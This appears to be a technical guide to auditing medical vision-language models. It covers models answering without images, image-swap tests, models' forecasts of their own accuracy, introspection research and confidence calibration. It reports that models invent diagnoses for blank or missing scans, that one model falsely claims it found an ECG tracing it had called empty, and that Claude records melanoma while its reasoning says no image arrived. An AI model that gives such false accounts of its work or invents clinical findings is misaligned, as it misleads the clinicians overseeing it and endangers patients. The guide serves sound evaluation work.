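The mirage score has a flaw of its own, since it counts lucky guesses as retained ability. Suppose each question has four options and a model gets 60% right with images and 45% without. The score is 45/60 = 0.75. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model's advantage over chance is 35 points with images and 20 without:

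chance-corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) = (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) ≈ 0.57

In the published results on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with four options in the version used here, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% right with images and 47.9% without. The share of its accuracy that it keeps without images drops from 0.63 to 0.45 after the correction for guessing, which is still a large share.

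The score a model can get by chance can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If 90% of the answers in a yes-or-no set are "yes", a model can score 90% by always answering "yes", so the auditor should subtract the score of the best constant answer or use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The auditor should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer, as a good system should.

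Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. That is probably too many, because three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 49% of questions. The method would therefore delete about half of a benchmark even if its questions could be answered without the image only by guessing. The remaining questions are also unusually likely to have text that points to a wrong answer. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the cleaned one, which is worse than random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

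An auditor who wants to measure leaks shouldn't tell the model that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most question categories. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this notice in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. They infer that a model behaving as though it has an image can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They may be right, but the notice also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model knew the image was missing.

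### Whether the answer follows the X-ray

Removing the image shows how a model answers without it, but not whether the model uses the image properly when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this by swapping X-rays between patients. They gave eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with one that had the opposite label and, as a control, with another patient's X-ray that had the same label. Without the control, a model that changes its answer whenever the picture changes could appear to be reading the X-ray.

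The table shows the share of each multimodal model's originally correct answers that changed. A model that read images perfectly would score 100% in the first column of numbers and 0% in the second.

| Model | Changed with an opposite-label X-ray | Changed with a same-label X-ray | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | Uses the image |
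| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | Ignores the image |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often whether or not the finding changed. Even the three models that use the image kept about half of their correct answers when the swap made those answers wrong.

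Some of this shortfall may come from difficult X-rays or faulty labels, since a classifier that used only the images changed just 59.5% of its correct answers when given X-rays with the opposite label. But on a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden these differences. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on these questions, more than any of the multimodal models that used the X-ray.

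A model that uses X-rays may still fail to notice when it hasn't received one. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Gemma declined to answer most questions about findings, usually explaining that "there is no chest". Qwen3-VL and MedGemma said "no" whenever they answered. The cat photograph does show no collapsed lung, but a hospital's records would show a negative chest X-ray. With no image at all, Gemma declined every question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL still gave 64% of the answers it had originally got right.

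Larger commercial models also have trouble following a changed image. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a previously wrong option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read, so the whole drop can't be attributed to a failure to use the image.

### Noticing that the images are wrong

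Before reading a scan, a radiologist checks that it shows the right body part, from the right angle and the right way up. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) turns these checks into 1,880 tasks. In each task, the model sees a grid of four or nine images and has to find the one that doesn't belong or, in 705 of the tasks, recognise that they all do. The odd image might be upside down, show a different body part, or come from a different kind of scanner.

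The best of 17 models averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. False alarms were a large part of the problem. When nothing was wrong with a set, the expert was right 95.7% of the time, but the models' scores ranged from 2.9% to 64.1%. The lowest-scoring model, Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly always reported a fault in these sets, so hospital staff who used it to screen uploads would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

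The answer format greatly changed the results. MedGemma found the odd image in 86.1% of tasks when it answered in its own words, but in only 23.6% when it chose from a list. An auditor therefore has to test a model with the answer format used in the finished product. The commercial models in this study were small or older ones, such as GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. The tasks are still useful, especially those where the right response is that nothing is wrong.

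Sometimes a model receives an image with the relevant part hidden. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model declined in only 12% of cases and otherwise defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked it to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined in 72%. This prompt also made it more accurate on ordinary photographs.

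Asking for a description is easy and worth trying, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. More than a quarter of the masked photographs still received a diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe the image before diagnosing it, and it described images that didn't exist. Asking for a description may help a model notice that part of a real photograph is hidden, but it may also lead the model to invent more when there is no photograph.

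### Admitting the image is blank and answering anyway

Felizzi and colleagues tested a leading VLM on 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination, each with an ECG, scan or other medical image. They then replaced each image with a white rectangle of the same size. The instructions allowed the model to abstain. Its responses to 35 questions mentioned that the image was blank, but 29 of those responses still gave a confident answer.

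In one case, the model wrote that the ECG was empty and listed the features it couldn't assess. It then chose a diagnosis because the examination format required one. When asked only to reconsider, it wrote that it had looked again and found a tracing. This was a false account of its reasons, and such accounts need a separate test.

An operator can't recognise answers given with a blank image by their quality or by how firmly the model defends them. With a blank image, the model got 37 of the 38 questions right that it could reliably answer from the text. When Felizzi and colleagues told it that three specialists had agreed on a different answer, it abandoned 98.1% of its answers with blank images and 94.4% with real ones, so giving way revealed almost nothing about whether it had seen an image. The model had properly abstained on a few questions, but under pressure it answered those too.

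When a model diagnoses an image despite recognizing that it is missing, the contradiction is more dangerous if software reads only part of the output. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) asked three commercial models to diagnose missing images and enter the results in a form that accepted an empty diagnosis. When the prompt described the patient as a 65-year-old white man with a skin mole, Claude Opus 4.7 entered melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. In 62 of those runs, its written reasoning stated that the image was missing.

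Software that copied only the diagnosis would have recorded 94 melanomas, while an auditor who read only the reasoning would have counted most of those runs as refusals. A separate field for whether an image was present didn't help, since Claude marked it "true" in all 100 runs. It is safer for the software to check that the file arrived and contains a picture, and to block any diagnosis if either check fails.

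### Does the question invite the error?

One might object that the researchers tricked the models. A question about the fracture in "this chest X-ray" presupposes that there is an X-ray, and Vohra's prompt went further by falsely stating that one image was attached. A cooperative model might take the user's word for it.

The wording does have a large effect. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' chat products than through their APIs, the connections that other software uses to reach a model. Adding the false attachment count removed most of that advantage. In Vohra's study, changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" took Claude from 94 melanoma diagnoses in 100 runs to none, so an auditor who had tried only the second wording would have passed the model. But wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 on the skin test where its answers depended most on the patient's description.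 It named the same condition in 62% of runs with one wording and 65% with the other.

A strict answer format can also make a model more likely to answer a question about an image it wasn't given. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that used questions about charts but removed the charts. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt set strict output requirements, such as giving only a whole number, and 54% of the time when the requirements were looser. The format therefore explains part of the failure, but even under the looser requirements GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5.1, which attempted an answer about 34% of the time under either kind of prompt.

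The objection is a good reason not to treat any mirage rate as a fixed property of a model, but it doesn't justify dismissing the failures. When an upload fails in a clinic, the typed request is still worded as if there were a scan, and the software may still report an attachment. Such a prompt also doesn't force a model to invent anything. In Vohra's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same requests as Claude and GPT-5.4 and almost always declined.

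The auditor should test the prompt that operators will use, then test it again with a line that allows the model to decline and a response format that includes a place to do so. If the second version does much better, the organisation should adopt it. The auditor should also vary the names of body parts and the descriptions of patients, since either can determine whether a model refuses. The organisation can keep the blank images for checks after release.

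Models in 2026 still show the fault, but some much more than others. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the three models invented a diagnosis in 18% of Vohra's nearly 11,700 runs and declined in the rest. Vohra combined 12 patient descriptions with three types of image, and GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did so in more than a few per cent of runs for any combination. Gemini 3 Pro had invented diagnoses freely when Asadi and colleagues gave it a very similar request, so Google's newer model may have improved. The form's option to leave the diagnosis empty may also have helped.

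Other recent results are less encouraging. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs on questions from ten fields. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported rates of 45.0% to 88.2% for their ten models before they were trained to decline, and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. These rates include responses to blank or unrelated images, so they aren't directly comparable with Vohra's.

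Vohra didn't test GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, and the results for their predecessors aren't a reliable guide to how they would perform. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on missing charts, while Gemini seems to have improved between versions. A hospital that upgrades its model should therefore repeat the image-removal test, even if the previous version passed.

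## Testing the model's forecasts of its own accuracy

A model that passes the image-removal test may still do badly on particular kinds of tasks. Asking it to forecast its accuracy on each kind seems to be the quickest way to find these weaknesses, but the auditor should compare the forecasts with the model's actual scores before anyone relies on them.

### Collecting and scoring forecasts

Kim and Moon ran the most thorough test of such forecasts in November 2026. An auditor can adapt their procedure to the system's own work:

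1. Divide the work into kinds of task, such as finding fractures or measuring tumours, and list the image conditions that occur in use, such as low resolution. Collect questions with known answers for each.
2. In a fresh session, describe one kind in a sentence, show two example questions with their images, and ask what percentage of 100 new questions like these the model would get right. Average the replies over several wordings.
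3. Show two kinds together and ask on which the model would do better. Do this in both orders.
4. Only now run the model on the test questions, which must not include the examples.
5. Compare the level, which is the average forecast minus the average accuracy.
6. Compare the order. For each pair of kinds, check whether the model gave the lower forecast to the kind on which it scored lower.

Presenting pairs in both orders matters because 67% of the direct choices in Kim and Moon's study named whichever kind of task came first. The auditor also has to make sure that the model is forecasting instead of solving the problem first. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 text models whether they could solve particular problems, and found that models trained to reason often solved the mathematics problems before answering and reported the outcome.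 This is harder when the auditor asks about a kind of task instead of a single question.

The tests grouped into one kind also have to give consistent results. Kim and Moon asked about 13 kinds but scored only 11. They dropped one because its benchmarks ranked the models differently, and another because it barely separated the models. A hospital that pools all its chest X-rays into one kind could be combining sets of images that would rank the models differently, without noticing.

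### Wrong level and wrong order

Kim and Moon put 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks to 27 open VLMs and 6 proprietary ones. One open model often failed to give its forecasts in the required format and was excluded. On average, the remaining 26 open models forecast 84% accuracy but reached 72%, and 23 of them were too optimistic. The strongest proprietary models were too pessimistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecast was 12 points below its actual accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 18 points below. An organisation that relied on Claude Sonnet's forecast might reject a good system or pay for checks it doesn't need.

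The models' forecasts were worse at ranking kinds by difficulty. The open models forecast lower accuracy on the harder of two kinds in 52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy counted for more. Using the average accuracy of the other open models to predict the harder kind was right in 94% of pairs, and none of the 26 models matched that. More accurate models were no better at this than less accurate ones. When Kim and Moon asked directly which of two kinds a model would do better on, the models chose correctly only 42% of the time. In each of the ten pairs with the largest gaps, more models chose the kind they were worse at than the kind they were better at.

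The 52% figure depends somewhat on the prompt. It rose to between 58% and 68% with other example questions, so the forecasts are probably a little better than chance, though still far from 94%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model to beat the other models' average, by 85% to 70%, but it got only 49% of the direct choices right. Such a large disagreement between a model's two kinds of answer makes it hard to conclude that the model knows its weaknesses.

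These models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and none of the six proprietary models is its maker's strongest. Kim and Moon repeated the test on two open models with reasoning turned on. Both became less overconfident, and their forecasts put more pairs of kinds in the right order, rising from 21% to 56% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 64% to 78% for Gemma-4-31B. Their direct choices stayed at or below chance.

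### Shared difficulty and a model's own weaknesses

The other models' average does so well because models mostly do poorly on the same things. Kim and Moon broke down the variation in the open models' scores. How hard each kind was accounted for 44% and each model's overall level for 36%. The remaining 20% came from models doing better or worse on particular kinds than those two factors would suggest.

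A model could forecast its own accuracy well without any information about itself. For example, it could learn from text about vision-language models that they are bad at mathematics with diagrams, and if it predicts the same of itself, it will usually be right. This forecast is useful to an organisation with nothing better to go on, but another model could have made it too, and it would miss any weakness that this model has and others lack.

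To find out whether forecasts contain anything more, Kim and Moon used a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two things move together after removing what a third thing explains. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each kind of task, compute the other models' average accuracy.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts this model's accuracy from that average: accuracy = *a* + *b* × average. The gap between the model's real accuracy and the line shows where it is unusually strong or weak.
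3. Fit a second line in the same way to the model's forecasts. The gap now shows where the model expects to be unusually strong or weak.
4. Correlate the two sets of gaps. A score of +1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The table works through five of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The "line" columns follow from the published scores and gaps.

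| Kind of task | Accuracy | Line | Gap | Forecast | Line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small details in large images | 76% | 68% | +8 | 82% | 86% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | 75% | +6 | 98% | 85% | +13 |
| Counting | 77% | 74% | +3 | 87% | 86% | +1 |
| Spatial relations | 88% | 92% | −4 | 80% | 83% | −3 |
| Visual mathematics | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | 88% | −6 |

The model's forecast is unusually high for reading text, where it does better than its peers' scores suggest, and unusually low for visual mathematics, where it is unusually weak. But its forecast is too low for finding small details, its greatest relative strength. Across all 11 kinds of task, the correlation between its relative accuracy and its relative forecasts is +0.33.

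The calculation removes the overall level of the forecasts, because adding 10 points to every forecast only moves the line. It also removes shared difficulty, because forecasts that exactly follow the other models' average leave no gaps from the line. Only the pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses remains, so GLM-4.6V-Flash can have a positive score even though its 82% forecast for mathematics was very inaccurate.

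Across the 26 open models, the average was +0.12. When Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves, the result was −0.01. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.13 just includes zero, and the difference almost disappeared with other example questions. These models' forecasts contain little, if any, information about their own particular weaknesses.

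When forecasting their own accuracy, the models don't even make full use of what they have learned about VLMs in general. Kim and Moon also asked them for forecasts about "a typical vision-language model". Those forecasts matched the general order of difficulty in 60% of pairs, compared with 46% for the models' forecasts about themselves. They also predicted each model's own accuracy better than its forecasts about itself did.

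Moran and Whiting found a similar pattern for individual text questions. For seven combinations of a model and a benchmark, they tested whether the model's own "yes, I can answer this" predicted its success better than the average reply of all the models did. The average was the better predictor in six cases and practically tied in the seventh. Neither was much use on legal reasoning, where the replies of the Gemini Flash model they examined ranked its right answers above its wrong ones 47% of the time, and the average reply did so 53% of the time.

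### Degraded and crowded images

Each image condition needs its own forecast, because a system that does well on sharp test images may be given blurred ones in use. Kim and Moon reduced image resolution in steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and applied blur, compression, noise and grey rectangles covering part of the image. For counting, they used photographs of 1 to 50 objects. At each level, they showed the model three examples and asked it to forecast its accuracy, then compared the predicted drop with the actual one.

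The models underestimated how much crowding would lower their accuracy and overestimated the effect of blur. All 27 open models lost more accuracy than they forecast as the number of objects grew, and 22 of them gave nearly the same forecast for 21–50 objects as for 1–3. With blur, 23 of 25 models forecast a larger drop than occurred. Many forecast an accuracy near zero, although a model can still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

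In every condition, the other models' average drop in accuracy predicted nearly every open model's drop better than the model's own forecast did. On blur, compression, noise and covering, the forecasts from GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed the real drop by only 2 and 3 points more than the other models' average did, compared with 15 points more for the open models. On crowded images, Claude Sonnet's forecast was much more accurate than the other models' average, because its counting accuracy fell far less than that of the open models.

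A laboratory that wants a VLM to count cells should test it on crowded slides, because the model's forecast of its own accuracy would probably be the same for a crowded slide as for a sparse one.

### Feedback and training

Kim and Moon tried to improve the forecasts by adding to the prompt a record of up to 15 earlier questions of the same kind, with the model's answers and whether each was right. The forecasts' average error fell from 22 points to 12. Most of the improvement came from showing which answers were right, since the same record without that information reduced the error only to 19 points.

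However, the models made poor use of the record. Repeating the share of right answers in it would have given an error of only 9 points. When Kim and Moon presented another model's record as the model's own, the forecast moved towards that record by about 5 points for every 10 points of difference between the two, so the models were apparently using the score they were shown regardless of which model had earned it.

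Training had much the same effect. Kim and Moon fine-tuned three open models to forecast their accuracy, then tested the forecasts on kinds left out of the training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on these kinds by 13 to 16 points. Afterwards, their forecasts were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy on average. Two of the models, when trained instead on the scores of a less accurate model, underestimated their accuracy by 8 and 9 points.

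Training did not teach the three models their own weaknesses. They chose the better of two unseen kinds in only 48% to 68% of pairs, compared with at least 94% for the other models' average. None had a reliably better partial correlation after training on its own scores than after training on another model's. An auditor who checked only the level would conclude that the training had worked.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten text models to forecast their accuracy on individual questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated forecasts had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, a read-out from their internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the first is based on what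 the models said.

The forecasts followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they followed *output consistency*, which is how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. One model's forecasts on unseen medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Consistency and accuracy usually agree, since a competent model tends to favour the right answer. But when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, its forecast is still high. A hospital most needs a warning about these errors, because repeating the question won't reveal them either.

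### Answer probability on unmarked questions

The probabilities that a model assigned to its own replies were more informative than its forecasts. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of the same kind, without marking the answers, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to its replies. They then applied the same four steps to these averages as to the forecasts.

| Signal | Average partial correlation, open models | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
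|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before answering | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

With five questions, the score was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models, and its 95% interval was +0.18 to +0.34. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the signal doesn't come from the questions. The score also tracked how much accuracy a model lost at lower resolution. But when Kim and Moon asked the models right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, the stated figures scored only +0.13, so they lacked most of the information present in the models' computation.

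A correlation of +0.26 is weak, and it applies only to the variation that shared difficulty doesn't explain. To test each signal in practice, Kim and Moon used it to decide which kinds of task to pass to a stronger system first. On their scale, a random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. The models' forecasts scored 0.02, answer probability on five questions scored 0.11, and the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. Answer probability gives some indication of where a model differs from its peers, but it is a poor guide to which kinds of task are hard.

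It may also be unavailable. Only two of the six proprietary models returned the probabilities at all.

### Do models have special access to themselves?

These results bear on a dispute about whether a model has *special access* to itself, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. If it does, better prompts or training might eventually produce trustworthy forecasts. All the studies in this dispute except Kim and Moon's used only text.

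*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies to imagined prompts, such as the second letter of the reply or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's replies, using the same data. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although the training included no new examples of self-prediction.

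The same experiments showed limits to this advantage. Before the special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when the user challenged it.

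Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best without inspecting anything, simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A fair test needs to compare the model with a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin.

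This result weakens the evidence in *Me, Myself, and π* by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), which found that even without training in self-prediction, models predict their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of a reply, better than other models can predict it. Those other models were not nearly identical to the models they predicted, so similarity could explain the advantage. The result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction.

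A second line of evidence comes from altering a model's internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the activity of Claude models during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, often before their own output could have revealed it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

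Singh and colleagues point out that in this design, "someone altered my internal activity" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with the concept, but its internal activity was left unaltered. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models, so their results show only that passing the original test isn't enough to establish that a model can recognize changes to its internal activity.

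Models may well have some kind of special access to their own internal states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from internal activity whether a model would answer correctly. Another model's activity usually worked as well as the model's own, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%, but it had none on mathematics. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose according to hidden preferences without teaching it to describe them. Its descriptions were poor at first but became accurate with much more training, and by then the same parts of the network contributed more to both choosing and describing.

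Much of this dispute is irrelevant to an auditor because most of it concerns whether a model can report or predict its own behaviour. An accuracy forecast also depends on whether that behaviour is correct, and Binder and colleagues note that a model has no direct access to that. A model could predict perfectly that it will answer "pneumonia" without detecting that the patient has a tumour.

To predict a refusal, a model only has to predict its own behaviour. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four text models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in fresh sessions. The models' predictions were right between 80.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 95.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time. On requests that a model refused in some versions and answered in others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

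These results are much better than any accuracy forecast above, but they aren't good evidence of special access. Gondil didn't test whether another model could have predicted the refusals equally well, and for obviously harmful requests it probably could have. But organisations would most want to ask about borderline requests. A hospital that needs to know whether a system will refuse photographs of injuries would do better to submit some than to ask the system.

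### What to use instead of the forecast

The auditor should replace the forecast with measured accuracy for each kind of task and each image condition that matters. For a model that gets about 80% right, 100 marked questions give a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, and 400 give about 4. The auditor should use the most questions where a wrong forecast would do the most harm.

Where marked questions are scarce, other models' results can help. Kim and Moon combined the model's score on a few questions with the other models' average, giving the average more weight when the record was short. With 15 questions per kind, the error was 6 points, about half that of the models' own forecasts from the same record. With only two questions it was still under 8. A simple version of such an estimate is:

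estimate = (right answers + *w* × other models' average) / (questions + *w*)

Here *w* is the weight given to the other models' average, measured in questions. Suppose the model gets 9 of 15 questions right, other models average 80%, and *w* is 30. The estimate is (9 + 24) / 45, or 73%. The auditor can choose *w* by testing which value works best on kinds of question that have many marked examples.

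Computing the other models' average also requires marked questions, and an auditor who has those can usually test the model itself. The average is therefore most useful when it is already available from published benchmarks or earlier audits. It can't reveal a weakness that only the model being tested has, and for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned on, using it to pick the harder kind worked in only 51% of pairs. For a frontier model, an average over much weaker models may be misleading.

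Answer probability could help an auditor decide which kinds of question to check more closely. If a model's answer probability on one kind of question is much lower than its results on other kinds and the results of comparable models would suggest, the auditor should mark more questions of that kind. Nobody has tested this use, but it takes little extra work and relies on answer probability only for what it seems able to show.

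Users may still ask the system how accurate it is after an audit, so the software should display the measured score directly rather than rely on the model to quote it. When Kim and Moon put the number of right answers in the prompt, the models' forecasts often differed from that score, and 89% of those that differed were higher.

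## Testing the confidence stated with each answer

The confidence a model states with each answer could show a radiologist which of today's scans to reread, if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Even a perfect accuracy forecast can't do this, because it covers a whole type of task. To test the stated confidence, the auditor gives the system questions with known answers in the format operators will see, records the confidence stated with each answer, and computes three scores.

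### Three scores and a worked example

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The auditor sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten or fifteen bands of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

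The *Brier score* compares each figure with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both make the score worse.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for people's judgments:

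AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

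The ECE is (150/200) × 0.25 + (50/200) × 0, or about 0.19, and the Brier score is 0.26. The 135 right answers and 65 wrong ones form 8,775 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 105 × 20 = 2,100 of them, and 105 × 45 + 30 × 20 = 5,325 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (2,100 + 2,662.5) / 8,775, or about 0.54.

Relabeling every "95%" as "70%" corrects the confidence levels and brings the ECE to zero, but the AUROC is still 0.54 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The Brier score improves to 0.218, barely better than the 0.219 the model would get by stating its overall accuracy of 67.5% every time. The ranking is still almost useless for finding errors. A radiologist who rechecks the 50 less confident answers finds 20 of the 65 errors, while rechecking 50 at random would find about 16.

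### Overconfidence on medical images

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open VLMs from three families on 2,012 questions about 799 radiology images. They measured confidence both as the number a model stated and as *agreement*, the share of 20 sampled answers to the same question that matched the most common one.

Their comparison of model sizes uses agreement. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points on average. Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters got 56% of answers right with 86% confidence, and the 32-billion-parameter version got 65% right with 95% confidence, a gap of about 30 points in both cases. Across 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger one was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. The true gaps may be slightly smaller, because the language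 model that marked the open answers was stricter than a human expert. In a sample of 125 answers, it rejected 19 that the expert accepted and accepted 6 that the expert rejected.

Stated confidence was no better. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its ECE averaged 0.24 on yes-or-no questions and 0.42 on open questions. Byun and colleagues tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, warning of punishment for confident errors, asking for the confidence in a separate query, and asking for words instead of percentages, but none of these helped consistently. Words such as "highly likely" cut the ECE of the smallest Qwen model from 0.41 to 0.36 on open questions but raised it from 0.20 to 0.37 on yes-or-no questions. Asking for three guesses with a probability for each worked better on average but left an ECE of 0.36 on open questions.

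In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) audited only the stated confidence of six VLMs on brain scans. They showed the models 4,032 single MRI slices from 250 people, plus 70 images that were not brain scans. They asked for each image's scan type and plane, whether it showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and on which side. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

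| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence in wrong answers | Share of errors stated at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 96.8% | about 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 94.9% | about 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 91.7% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 81.9% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 92.2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 84.4% | 73% |

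Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model, but it also stated the highest confidence in its wrong answers. A clinic that rechecked every answer with a stated confidence below 80% would have caught almost none of its errors. The audit doesn't report AUROC, but its figures imply that the model's confidence in right answers averaged at most about 98%, so average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by little more than a percentage point. Each of the six models would have had a better Brier score if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Gemma-4-12B's score would have improved from 0.31 to 0.22.

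Gemma-4-12B's result shows that an organisation can't take high accuracy as evidence of reliable confidence. It doesn't establish that more accurate models are more confident in their wrong answers, because it comes from one model, which also processes images differently from the others. Medical training doesn't guarantee reliable confidence either. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma-3, was better than the original at detecting tumours but slightly more confident in its wrong answers. All six models did little better than chance at identifying which side the tumour was on.

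Neither study tested the strongest commercial models. The largest model in either study has 38 billion parameters, so an auditor needs to test a frontier system separately.

### Rescaling the stated figure

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and converts its figures. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, *a* and *d*, to a set of marked answers:

corrected confidence = σ(*a* × stated confidence + *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

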